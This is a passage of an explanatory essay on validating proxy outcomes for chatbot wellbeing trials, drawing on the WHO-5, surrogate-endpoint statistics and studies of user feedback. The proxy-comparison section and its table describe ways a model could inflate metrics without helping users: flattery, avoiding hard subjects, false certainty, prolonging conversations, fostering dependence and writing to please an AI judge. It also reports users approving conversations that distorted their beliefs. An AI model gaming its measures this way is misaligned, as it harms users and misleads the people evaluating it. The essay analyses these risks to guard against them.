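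Chatbot researchers have chosen different instruments from among these. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) measured loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and problematic use. A chatbot that helped Dana pass the exam but left those four unchanged would appear to have had no effect. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial with students, measured mood and loneliness every two weeks for six weeks, and also included scales for flourishing, resilience and belonging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) used six single-question measures to keep its survey short, then averaged them. Three of the six concern other people (loneliness, social support and belonging), so relationships make up half the score.

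For a month's trial of a general chatbot, the WHO-5 is probably the most practical main outcome, as long as the company also uses the Lubben scale and a measure of dependence to catch harms that the WHO-5 would miss. Choosing it means giving most weight to how people feel, and the company should say so. It should also name the main outcome before it sees any data. With six unrelated measures and the usual 5 percent threshold for each, a chatbot that has no effect has a 26 percent chance of appearing to change at least one.

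### When a score measures what it is supposed to measure

The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025) advises drug companies on using questionnaires and similar measures as trial outcomes. Under this guidance, a measure is valid for a particular use only if evidence and theory support the proposed interpretation of its scores. The PHQ-9 can therefore be valid for detecting depression but not for showing that a chatbot improved the lives of healthy users.

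*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than random error. The FDA recommends testing it by giving the measure twice, a week or two apart, to people whose condition hasn't changed. Cronbach's alpha, also common, shows how closely people's answers to the questions in a scale agree with one another. The six questions in *Living with AI Companions* had an alpha of 0.88, roughly what they would have if every pair correlated at 0.55. The FDA warns that such agreement may not be enough, because it doesn't show whether the same person would score the same next week.

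Low reliability matters here because it makes a proxy look less closely related to the outcome than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of outcome)

Suppose a user's typical mood correlates at 0.6 with their wellbeing, a single mood rating has a reliability of 0.5, and the wellbeing questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. A single rating will then correlate with the questionnaire at only 0.38. If the company averages 14 ratings per user, the reliability of the average rises to 0.93 and the observed correlation to 0.52. Averaging reduces only random error, so if users rate politeness when the company wants to know about mood, the average will still measure politeness.

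*Construct validity* concerns that second problem, whether a score reflects the thing it is named after. The FDA describes several ways to check. Researchers can interview people about how they understood a question. If some users take "How satisfied are you?" to be about accuracy and others about speed, their answers shouldn't be averaged together. Researchers can also compare the score with other measures of the same thing, or test whether it separates groups known to differ, such as people who have recently lost a job and people who haven't.

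The developer of a scale with several questions also has to decide how the questions relate to one another. In one kind of scale, a single underlying state drives all the answers, as low mood might lower every answer on the WHO-5. In the other kind, the questions measure components that together define the concept, as relationships and accomplishment do in the PERMA Profiler. These components needn't correlate, but the developer has to justify which ones to include and how much each counts. For wellbeing, justifying those choices raises the disagreement over Dana again.

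*Measurement invariance* means that a scale works the same way in different groups. Statisticians describe each answer as

answer = a + b × wellbeing + error

where a is the starting level and b is the number of points by which the answer rises with each unit of wellbeing. The weakest form of invariance, called configural, requires that the same questions belong together in every group. Metric invariance adds that b is the same, and scalar invariance adds that a is the same too. Only with scalar invariance can researchers compare the groups' average scores directly.

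In *Measurement Invariance of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index*, Cosma, Költő and colleagues (2022) tested whether the index works the same way across countries, using data from 74,071 schoolchildren in 15 countries and regions. A model in which the five questions reflect one underlying state fitted well in only three of the 15. After the team dropped the question about feeling cheerful, the other four reached metric invariance across countries but not scalar invariance. The failure was modest in the pooled data, where one fit index narrowly missed its limit (0.084 against 0.08) and three others were good. An earlier study of adults that the team cites also found metric but not scalar invariance, so a company shouldn't use WHO-5 averages to conclude that its users in one country are happier than those in another.

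Randomization protects a trial comparing two chatbots from much of the bias caused by differences in how people answer wellbeing questions. If people in one country answer half a point lower at the same level of wellbeing, they do so with both chatbots, and the half point cancels when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. But if one chatbot changes how people answer, that change doesn't cancel.

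Such a change is called *response shift*. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, the term dates from a 1979 study of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards the participants rated themselves as more dogmatic, although in interviews they described the course as helpful. The researchers suspected that the course had changed what the participants counted as dogmatic. They proposed asking people at the end to rate again how they had been at the start, a method now called the then-test. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* illustrates the idea with a patient who rates his pain as 8 before treatment and 5 afterwards. He then decides that the first rating should have been 6, so by his new standard his pain fell by one point instead of three.

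People can also change how much they care about different parts of life, or what they take a word such as "companionship" to mean. Both are forms of response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies and found response shift in 130 of them, but in only 16 percent of the individual tests. Changes in people's standards typically moved scores by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 4 to 6 points, which could be as large as the whole effect of a chatbot. Most of this research concerns people who are ill, and illness probably changes standards more than a chatbot does. The then-test, which asks people to rate their earlier state again, also relies on them remembering how they felt.

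A chatbot could still change the standards users apply when they rate their wellbeing. *Response shifting*, a review of interview studies, links changes in patients' standards to comparisons with people in poorer health. A chatbot that kept reminding users how much worse off others are might raise their wellbeing scores without changing anything else in their lives. Researchers can guard against this by including some factual questions, such as how many friends a person saw last month, because a new standard has less effect on those answers.

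### Six candidate proxies

**Mood just after a chat.** This proxy records a momentary feeling, usually with one question. Many apps collect it with a slider. The FDA generally advises against sliders, because the line's length varies between screens and more answers go missing, and prefers scales that use numbers or words. Comparing mood before and after a chat doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect, because people often open a chatbot when they feel low and many would have felt better an hour later anyway. A model can raise the rating by praising the user just before the question appears, or by avoiding a subject the user needs to face.

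**Thumbs-up clicks** are rare. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 software developers sent a coding assistant about 36,000 messages over nine weeks and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6 percent. Complaints are also hard to interpret, because they may stem from the user's own unclear request or from the model's refusal to answer (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025).

Users can also approve of conversations that mislead them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used an AI classifier to look for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or making a personal decision for the user. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted a false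 belief. The share was lower where users' actions or value judgements had been distorted, often because those users expressed regret. The comparison can't show how the same users would have rated a better reply, but it does show that a thumbs-up records approval at the time, from people who may not yet know that anything is wrong.

**Satisfaction score.** A pop-up survey after a conversation measures satisfaction more directly than a thumbs-up button, but it misses people in a similar way. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25 percent of user messages, since satisfied users often leave without comment. Some developers therefore use software to infer satisfaction from what users write next. In *Reading Between the Lines*, this method covered 67 percent of conversations but excluded those with only one user message, which likely include many where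 the user got an answer immediately.

Users also can't always judge the replies they receive. *Feedback by Design* (2026) identifies verifiability as one barrier to good feedback. A person who asks about a rash, for example, may have no way to check the reply. A model can then raise satisfaction by sounding certain.

**Time spent and return visits.** The company's servers record these for every user, so there are no missing data. But low numbers can be a good sign. A user who solves a tax problem in four minutes spends less time than one who needs forty, and a user who recovers from a breakup may stop coming back. A model can increase both measures by asking needless follow-up questions or making users feel guilty for leaving. Of the six candidates, these are the hardest to defend. Some questions help separate use from attachment. For example, *Living with AI Companions* asked people whether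 they felt out of touch when they hadn't used their chatbots for a while.

**Stated regret at follow-up.** A week or two after a user asks for advice, the company asks whether they regret acting on it. This comes closer to the target outcome than the other candidates, because by then the user has seen some of the consequences. The company has to ask because, as *Who's in Charge?* points out, people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The paper searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that users had taken actions at odds with their own values, such as regret at having sent a message Claude had drafted, and found them in about one in 5,500. Many of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret. A model can also keep regret low by giving advice so cautious that nobody acts on it.

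**An AI judge's rating of the transcript.** A second language model reads the conversation and scores it against a list of criteria. It covers every user without fatigue, but its only evidence about them is what they type. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person who doesn't mention distress may still be distressed, and that scores software infers from text are at best weak approximations that hold in particular contexts.

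Agreement with human raters is only partly reassuring. The judge in *Who's in Charge?* came within one level of the human rating more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had just four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Human raters who read the same transcript also don't know what happened after the conversation.

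Comparing a measure with an outcome is more useful. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge score 60 conversations between human sales agents and parents seeking partners for their adult children. The overall score correlated at only 0.27 with whether the parents bought the service. The score for finding out what the parents needed correlated at 0.37, and the score for remembering earlier parts of the conversation correlated at 0.02. A sale isn't wellbeing, and with 60 conversations the gap between 0.27 and 0.37 could be chance. But a company that used the judge's criteria without this check would have rewarded good memory for no apparent benefit. Judges can also have systematic biases, which a company has to correct for when it compares many chatbots.

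| Proxy | When the company gets it | Who is missing | How a model could improve it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood after a chat | Within minutes | People who close the app early | Praise the user, avoid hard subjects |
| Thumbs-up | During the chat | Nearly everyone | Agree with the user, say friendly goodbyes |
| Satisfaction score | At the end of the chat | People who leave once they have an answer | Sound certain about things the user can't check |
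| Time and return visits | Continuously | Nobody, but departures are ambiguous | Prolong conversations, encourage dependence |
| Stated regret | After a week or two | People who have quit or ignore the survey | Give advice too vague to act on |
| AI judge's rating | Within minutes | Nobody, but unspoken problems are invisible | Use phrases the judge rewards |

### Is it paternalistic to choose an outcome for users?

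Anderson and colleagues address the objection that a company that optimizes a chatbot for wellbeing imposes contested values on its users. Dana wants to pass an exam, but a company that has chosen the WHO-5 as its measure might give her a chatbot that recommends joining a choir. They reply that the wellbeing mode should be optional. Users would choose whether the chatbot simply carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them as a coach would. The chatbot would briefly explain any pushback, and users could overrule it or switch the mode off. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and they want those audited too.

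This is a good answer about how the chatbot behaves in conversation, but a weaker one about the outcome the company measures. Dana can choose the coach, but the company still decides what counts as successful coaching and uses the same questionnaire for everyone. One remedy is to let users help define the outcome. Sawatzky and colleagues describe a medical questionnaire, the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, in which patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them, rate how each is going, and divide 100 points among them by importance. Dana could give 60 points to the exam and none to the choir. However, this scoring method favours the desire account, and a user's score can rise because they changed the weights, even if nothing else in their life has changed.

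Making the mode optional also leaves anyone who doesn't turn it on with the ordinary chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, and people in that state may be unlikely to look for a settings menu. A company can protect them without steering anyone towards a particular idea of the good life if it uses the outcome only to check that a new version doesn't make people worse off. Although the three accounts differ about Dana, users are worse off on all of them if a chatbot leaves them miserable, friendless and further from their goals.

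The objection also applies to current practice. A company that trains on thumbs-up clicks has already chosen an outcome for its users, most of whom don't know what it is.

### Does follow-up invade privacy?

The second objection is that following people for weeks is intrusive and will produce answers too sparse and biased to be worth it. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies should collect as little as possible, only from people who agree, and in ways that protect privacy. They add that the alternative is to keep optimizing for engagement, which nobody audits even though it also affects people's lives in the long run.

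A company can estimate a chatbot's effect on the WHO-5 with little intrusion, because it only needs to know which version each volunteer had and how they answered five questions. It doesn't need to read any conversations. Of the six proxies, the AI judge is the most intrusive, because it processes everything a user writes. Phang and colleagues reduced the intrusion by having software label conversations automatically and storing only the labels, although they still linked the labels to individual accounts.

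Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting volunteers revise their consent during a study and using local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device. This noise largely cancels out when a company compares group averages, but it lowers reliability, so the company would need more volunteers and would see a weaker individual-level association.

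Bias is the more serious problem, and asking for consent makes it worse. Suppose a new chatbot raises the wellbeing of 900 users by 2 points each and lowers that of 100 others by 20 points each. The average effect is a loss of 0.2 points. If those 100 users stop using the product and ignore the survey, the company will measure an average gain of 2 points. People who consent may also differ from other users, and Mitchell and colleagues note that participants who know they are being observed may use a chatbot differently.

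A company can limit the bias from missing answers by recruiting people before it assigns them a version, paying them to answer even if they stop using the product, and reporting how many people dropped out of each group. The FDA encourages researchers to record why answers are missing. None of this requires more personal data about the people who do answer. A trial with a few thousand paid volunteers would also not involve the company's other users.

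## Testing a proxy within one trial

Suppose the company chooses the mood rating as its proxy and the WHO-5 on day 28 as its target outcome. It randomly assigns volunteers to the old chatbot or a new one and records both measures for everyone. Volunteers with higher mood ratings probably also have higher WHO-5 scores, but this correlation doesn't show that a chatbot that raises mood will also raise wellbeing.

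### The surrogate paradox

As with the heart drugs in CAST, the treatment may also affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy. In an invented example, a warmer chatbot raises users' average mood by 3 points on a 100-point scale, each worth 0.02 standard deviations (SD) of wellbeing a month later, but costs them 0.10 SD in lost time with friends. The net effect is

(3 × 0.02) − 0.10 = −0.04 SD

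The chatbot improved mood, and better mood improved wellbeing, but the chatbot made wellbeing worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this pattern the *surrogate paradox*. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) gives a real case. Hormone therapy after menopause lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease. But a placebo-controlled trial found that combined oestrogen and progestin increased cardiac events.

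A stronger correlation would not help. Suppose the correlation between mood and wellbeing were 1 in both groups, so that on a graph of wellbeing against mood each group's users fell on a straight line. The warmer chatbot's line would still lie 0.10 SD below the old one's, and a 3-point rise in mood would recover only 0.06 SD. For this reason, *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* advises against drawing conclusions, even in preliminary trials, from a proxy supported only by a high correlation.

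The paradox can also arise when the chatbot affects wellbeing only through mood. In a second invented example, a new chatbot helps most users slightly and hurts a few badly:

| Users | Change in mood | Wellbeing per point of mood | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +1 point | 0.01 SD | +0.01 SD |
| 10% | −5 points | 0.1 SD | −0.5 SD |
| Average | +0.4 points | | −0.041 SD |

This could happen if changes in mood matter more at the bottom of the scale. Suppose everyone rates their mood 6 out of 10 with the old chatbot. With the new one, 90 percent rate it 7 and 10 percent rate it 1. Going from 6 to 7 changes little in a person's life, but falling to 1 can mean sleepless nights and missed work.

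### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the classic test of a surrogate in 1989. He wanted a test for an effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) expresses this as four criteria. Let Z be the chatbot a user was assigned, S their mood and Y their wellbeing. Then f(Y | Z) is the distribution of wellbeing among users of a given chatbot.

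- The chatbot affects wellbeing: f(Y | Z) ≠ f(Y).
- The chatbot affects mood: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
- Mood is associated with wellbeing: f(Y | S) ≠ f(Y).
- Among users with the same mood, wellbeing doesn't depend on the chatbot: f(Y | S, Z) = f(Y | S).

The last criterion, here called *full capture*, is the demanding one. It means that once the company knows a user's mood, knowing which chatbot they had tells it nothing more about their wellbeing. To see why this matters, split each group by mood level:

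f(Y | Z) = sum over all moods s of f(Y | s, Z) × f(s | Z)

Under full capture, the first factor is the same for both chatbots. If the chatbots also produce the same spread of moods, the second factor is the same too, and so is wellbeing. A new chatbot therefore can't change wellbeing without changing the spread of moods.

The warmer chatbot fails this test because its users are 0.10 SD worse off than users of the old chatbot who have the same mood. But the uneven chatbot in the second example passes. Wellbeing in that example depends only on mood, in the same way for both chatbots, and all four criteria hold even though average mood rises and average wellbeing falls. This is possible because Prentice's criteria test whether there is an effect, not its direction. Full capture guarantees that the two averages move in the same direction only if each extra point of mood adds the same amount of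 wellbeing.

Even when full capture holds and the proxy predicts the outcome, a treatment can change the proxy without changing the overall outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example of this in which a treatment moves patients from the middle level of a three-level proxy to both ends. The gains and losses cancel, so 280 of the 500 patients in each group have the outcome event.

The criteria also require both measures to come from the same people. As Schultzberg points out, this rules out the usual offline test, in which an AI judge scores replies to a fixed set of prompts that no user in the trial wrote. To test an AI judge by these criteria, the company would need to have it score the volunteers' own conversations.

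### Why the test is hard to pass and easy to misread

For full capture, the mood rating would have to reflect every effect the chatbot has on a user's life, including through the advice they follow and the evenings they stay in. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard "very high, and probably unrealistic".

A proxy that fails Prentice's criterion can still be useful. Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis (2005), in *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points*, explain that the criterion is meant for testing whether a treatment has an effect and isn't necessary for estimating the effect's size. A company that knew how mood related to wellbeing under the warmer chatbot could correctly predict the 0.04 SD loss in wellbeing from mood alone. But it wouldn't know that relationship for a new chatbot unless it had already measured wellbeing or had good grounds for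 assuming that the relationship found in earlier trials still held.

The more common problem is that a proxy seems to pass because the trial was too small. A trial can disprove full capture by finding a difference between users with the same mood, but failing to find one doesn't prove there is none. Suppose the company tests the warmer chatbot with 200 people in each group. Its estimate of the remaining 0.10 SD difference will have a standard error of about 0.10 SD, so roughly four out of five such trials will find no statistically significant difference, and the company could then approve the mood rating. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, it would need well over a thousand people in each group.

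Some medical papers mistake a statistically insignificant remaining effect for evidence that a proxy captures the full treatment effect. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, counts the criterion as met when the remaining effect "becomes statistically insignificant". *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* takes P values above 0.10 as a sign that its proxies explain a cancer treatment's full effect on survival.

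An eye trial that Buyse and Molenberghs reanalysed shows how much a non-significant result can hide. It compared interferon with placebo in 190 people with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys central vision. The outcome was losing at least three lines of vision on an eye chart after a year, and the proxy was losing at least two lines after six months. Interferon was harmful. After a year, 54 percent of patients taking it had lost at least three lines, compared with 38 percent on placebo. The proxy very strongly predicted the outcome. Patients who had lost at least two lines at six months had about 19 times the odds of losing at least three by the end of the year, compared with patients who hadn't.

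After adjustment for the proxy, interferon's effect was no longer significant (P = 0.34), so on the usual reading the proxy met all four criteria. But interferon still multiplied the odds of losing three lines by 1.44, compared with 1.93 before the adjustment.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Laurence Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1992 that researchers estimate how much of the treatment effect the proxy accounts for:

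proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the proxy / total effect)

In the eye trial, with effects measured as log odds ratios, this is 1 − 0.36/0.66, or 45 percent. A proxy that seemed to pass Prentice's test therefore explained less than half of the harm. Even that figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −30 to 435 percent. Buyse and Molenberghs calculate that ten times as many patients would have narrowed the interval to between 22 and 75 percent.

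The interval is so wide because the formula divides by the total effect on the outcome, which is usually small and poorly measured. Freedman's team advised that the total effect should be at least four times its standard error. For the warmer chatbot's loss of 0.04 SD, that would take about 20,000 people in each group. A company with evidence that precise would no longer need a proxy to judge that chatbot, although the evidence could help it judge later ones.

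The proportion explained also isn't a true proportion. For the warmer chatbot it is 1 − (−0.10/−0.04), or −150 percent. If the lost time with friends did only 0.05 SD of harm, the total effect would be a gain of 0.01 SD and mood would "explain" 600 percent of it. A figure above 100 percent means that the chatbot does harm that the proxy misses, though a company might take it as excellent news about its proxy. For the uneven chatbot, an analysis that allowed for the changing value of a mood point would give 100 percent, even though average mood pointed in the wrong direction.

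Buyse and Molenberghs recommend reporting two other numbers. One is the *relative effect*, the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the proxy. The other is the individual-level association between proxy and outcome, adjusted for treatment. In the eye trial, the relative effect was 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.20 to 3.15. The adjusted association was clearly strong, with an odds ratio of 18.5 and an interval from 8.9 to 38.8. A trial of a few hundred people can therefore show convincingly that mood and wellbeing are associated, but very little about how much a gain in mood will improve wellbeing.

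### Comparing people with the same mood

A larger trial doesn't solve every problem with Prentice's test. Randomization makes the two groups alike at the start, but users rate their mood afterwards, and comparing only those with the same rating makes the groups differ again. Suppose a cheerful chatbot raises everyone's mood rating by 1 point. A user who rates their mood 8 with this chatbot would have rated it 7 with the old one, so at a rating of 8, the company is comparing people who are normally at 7 with people who are normally at 8. If the people normally at 8 have better jobs and more friends, the cheerful chatbot will look harmful even if it has no effect on anyone's wellbeing.

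The same bias can make a useless proxy pass. Suppose that mood has no effect on wellbeing and both reflect how someone's life is going, so that each extra point of mood goes with 0.1 SD more wellbeing. A new chatbot adds 1 point to everyone's mood and separately persuades some users to get a health problem treated, which raises average wellbeing by 0.1 SD. At any given mood, users of the new chatbot have slightly worse circumstances but better medical care, and the two effects on wellbeing cancel exactly, so full capture holds. But if the next version raises mood without getting anyone treated, it will do nothing for wellbeing.

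*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* attributes this weakness to common causes of the proxy and the outcome, which Prentice's criteria don't account for. These causes can bias the result because the analysis adjusts for mood but the experiment doesn't control it. The company can reduce the bias by recording health, income and friendships before the trial and adjusting for them, but it can't be sure that it has recorded every common cause.

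Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a different comparison in 2002, known as *principal surrogacy*. Every user has two potential moods, S₀ with the old chatbot and S₁ with the new one. The method separates users whose two moods are equal from those whose moods differ. The assigned chatbot can't change which group a person belongs to, so a comparison within either group is still randomized. According to *Hard, harder, hardest*, if a proxy is a good surrogate, the treatment should have little or no effect on the outcome in people whose proxy it doesn't change, and some effect in people whose proxy it does. Mood would fail this test if the warmer chatbot reduced some users' time with friends without changing their mood.

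Each volunteer uses only one of the chatbots during the month, so nobody can see both potential moods. Researchers have to infer who belongs in which group, which requires further assumptions. A company could get a rough idea by letting volunteers try both chatbots on different days, provided the first one's effect on mood has worn off before they try the second.

Principal surrogacy doesn't rule out the paradox either. The uneven chatbot changes everyone's mood, so it can't affect anyone's wellbeing without also affecting their mood. Chen, Geng and Jia showed that the paradox can occur with surrogates that meet Prentice's definition, the principal surrogate definition or the stricter definition of a strong surrogate.

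### What would rule the paradox out

In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele distinguished three sources of the paradox. First, the treatment may cause harm by a route that bypasses the proxy. Second, the proxy and the outcome may share a common cause. Both appeared in the medical cases. Third, the people whose proxy improves may not be the people for whom the proxy matters most, as with the uneven chatbot.

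Chen, Geng and Jia gave conditions that exclude the paradox, but they assume that the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy. That is hard to believe of a product that gives advice and takes up people's evenings. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that allow for other routes as long as their net effect isn't harmful. In the terms of the chatbot trial, they are:

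- With either chatbot, users in a better mood tend to have better wellbeing: P(Y > y | S = s) increases with s.
- The new chatbot doesn't reduce the share of users above any mood level: P(S₁ > s) ≥ P(S₀ > s) for every s.
- At any given mood, users of the new chatbot do at least as well as users of the old one: P(Y₁ > y | S₁ = s) ≥ P(Y₀ > y | S₀ = s) for every s.

Together, these conditions mean that the new chatbot shifts the group toward moods associated with higher average wellbeing, and that average wellbeing at each mood level is at least as high as with the old chatbot. Overall average wellbeing therefore can't fall. The conditions don't require mood to cause wellbeing, so common causes of the two don't undermine them within the trial.

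People in a better mood plausibly tend to have better wellbeing, but the company should check whether this holds at the top of the scale. If the highest mood ratings come from users who have become attached to the chatbot and rarely see other people, wellbeing could fall as ratings rise in that range.

The condition on the spread of moods is less certain to hold, because a chatbot that suits most people may upset some. But the company can check it in any A/B test, since it involves only mood. The uneven chatbot would fail the check immediately, because the share of users rating their mood above 5 falls from 100 to 90 percent, a drop that doesn't show in the average. The check works only if unhappy users still answer the mood question.

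The condition that users do at least as well at any given mood is the least plausible for chatbots. Lost time with friends, bad advice and growing dependence could each break it while mood ratings stay high. A company can make the condition more credible by also measuring likely side effects, for example by asking users how many hours they spent with friends that week. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine several short-term proxies into one prediction of a long-term outcome. Their method still assumes full capture, but by all the proxies together rather than by any single one. In the warmer chatbot's case, adding hours with friends to mood would be enough.

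Even when all three conditions hold, they rule out harm only on average. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that a treatment can harm some people's outcomes even if it worsens nobody's proxy score and improving that score harms nobody. A company worried about users in crisis would therefore have to look at their outcomes separately.

Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, point out that conditions of this kind are sufficient but not necessary, so a chatbot that breaks one may still be good for its users. They also point out that researchers can fully check the conditions only in a study that measured the outcome. Applying the result to a later chatbot tested on mood alone means assuming that mood still relates to wellbeing in the same way.

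They instead ask how wrong that assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. They take the relationship from the earlier study, generate many altered versions of it, and calculate the treatment's effect on the outcome under each one. If the calculated effect is harmful only under drastic alterations, the conclusion is fairly safe.

Even a small unmeasured harm could reverse the wellbeing gain predicted from the mood rating. Suppose an earlier trial found that each one-point rise in mood corresponded to a 0.02 SD gain in wellbeing, with no sign of side effects. A new chatbot that raises mood by 3 points would then have a predicted gain of 0.06 SD. If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 1.2 points out of 100, and any larger unmeasured harm would turn the gain into a loss. One trial can't show whether side effects of that size are common across chatbots, so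 the company also needs to know how the effects on mood and wellbeing compare across many trials.

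## Testing a proxy across many trials

To learn whether effects on mood predict effects on wellbeing, the company has to repeat its trial with other changes to the chatbot. Each trial contributes one pair of numbers, τ_S and τ_Y, however many people took part.

### Trial-level R²

Suppose the company has tested five edits to its chatbot's prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. The results below are invented, and both measures run from 0 to 100.

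| Prompt edit | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on mood | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Effect on WHO-5 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.4 |

The straight line that fits these pairs best is

predicted effect on WHO-5 = 0.44 × effect on mood − 0.04

*Trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the line accounts for. The squared distances of the five WHO-5 effects from their average add up to 2.14, and those from the line add up to 0.204, so R² is 1 − 0.204/2.14, or 0.90. An R² of 1 would mean that the effect on mood predicts the effect on wellbeing perfectly, while 0 would mean that the line predicts it no better than the average does.

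This calculation treats each effect as exact, although each is an estimate from a limited number of volunteers. Medical statisticians use models that allow for error in both effects. Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes published one in 1997 that needs only the summary results of each trial. In 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues published another that uses every patient's data, so it estimates the individual-level association as well as trial-level surrogacy. In *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues recommend both kinds of model and consider an unweighted line like the one above unsuitable.

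A proxy can predict outcomes well for individual patients but poorly across trials, as *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) shows for breast cancer. Among patients who took drugs before surgery, those whose tumours disappeared had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the rest. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, trial-level R² was only 0.03, so a treatment that made more tumours disappear was hardly more likely than others to prevent relapses.

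The time until relapse or death was a much better proxy in trials of drugs given after surgery for one type of breast cancer, predicting effects on survival with an R² of 0.85. It takes about 13 years for a fifth of these patients to die but only six for a fifth to relapse or die, so the proxy could halve the length of a trial.

Buyse and colleagues suggest several reasons why the disappearance of tumours fails as a proxy. One is that doctors may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose tumours remain, which brings their outcomes closer to those of patients whose tumours disappeared. A chatbot company that offers extra support to users who report low moods could weaken the link between mood and wellbeing in the same way.

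### How large an effect on the proxy is large enough

Even with an R² of 0.90, the company doesn't know how far mood has to rise before it can count on a gain in wellbeing. For a new prompt edit that raises mood by 2 points, the regression line predicts a WHO-5 gain of 0.84. But the 95 percent prediction interval, the range that should contain the edit's effect 95 percent of the time, runs from −0.1 to 1.8.

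The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the proxy at which this range excludes zero. For the five prompt edits, it is 2.3 points of mood. With hundreds of trials that produced the same line and the same scatter around it, the threshold would fall to about 1.3 points, because the company would know the line more precisely.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses whether medical treatments benefit patients, proposed cut-offs for judging surrogates in *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011). The cut-offs are given as values of R, the correlation between the two sets of effects, so they look stricter than they would as R².

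| R | Equivalent R² | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 0.72 or more | Valid |
| Between 0.7 and 0.85 | Between 0.49 and 0.72 | Unclear, so use the surrogate threshold effect |
| 0.7 or less | 0.49 or less | Not valid |

The correlation counts as high only if its 95 percent confidence interval lies entirely at or above 0.85. In unclear cases, a new drug can still pass if the whole confidence interval for its effect on the surrogate lies above the threshold effect. IQWiG also wants the validation studies to be reliable, and when their reliability is low, it draws no conclusion about patients.

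Few proxies meet this standard. R for the five prompt edits is 0.95, but with so few trials, the lower limit of its confidence interval is about 0.4. Even the successful breast cancer proxy narrowly misses the standard, with an R of 0.92 and a lower limit of 0.82. According to *Review of Surrogate Endpoints’ Acceptance Trends in German HTA*, German assessments cited surrogates 151 times between 2011 and June 2025, and the authorities accepted only six different ones.

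Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated a surrogate whose effects correlated at 0.85 with effects on survival. With five trials of 1,000 patients and drugs that cut the rates of both the surrogate event and death by 30 percent, the threshold method produced proof only about 40 percent of the time. Both researchers work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which would benefit from looser rules, but the finding that five trials are too few is unsurprising. A company that ran a month-long wellbeing trial for each release would collect about ten pairs a year at Meta's pace of one release every five weeks, so it would probably need to test several versions in parallel.

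Bujkiewicz and colleagues report that IQWiG is the only such agency to set a numerical minimum for the correlation. Guidance for its British counterpart, NICE, says such cut-offs may be unnecessary and recommends looking at the predicted effect and its uncertainty. IQWiG's *General Methods* (2025) acknowledges that there is no generally accepted criterion for validity.

The British approach suits a chatbot company better because the company needs to know how likely the next change is to make users worse off, and it can judge that from the prediction interval. R² is less useful because it rises when past changes differed more from one another, even if the predictions are no more accurate.

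### Why success within trials doesn't carry over

Schultzberg proves that a proxy can pass Prentice's criteria in every trial and still fail across trials. In the proof's example, every change raises mood, and wellbeing depends only on mood, but the effect of a one-point rise in mood on wellbeing differs from one change to the next. The four kinds of change below are equally common.

| Effect on mood | Wellbeing per point of mood | Effect on wellbeing |
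|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

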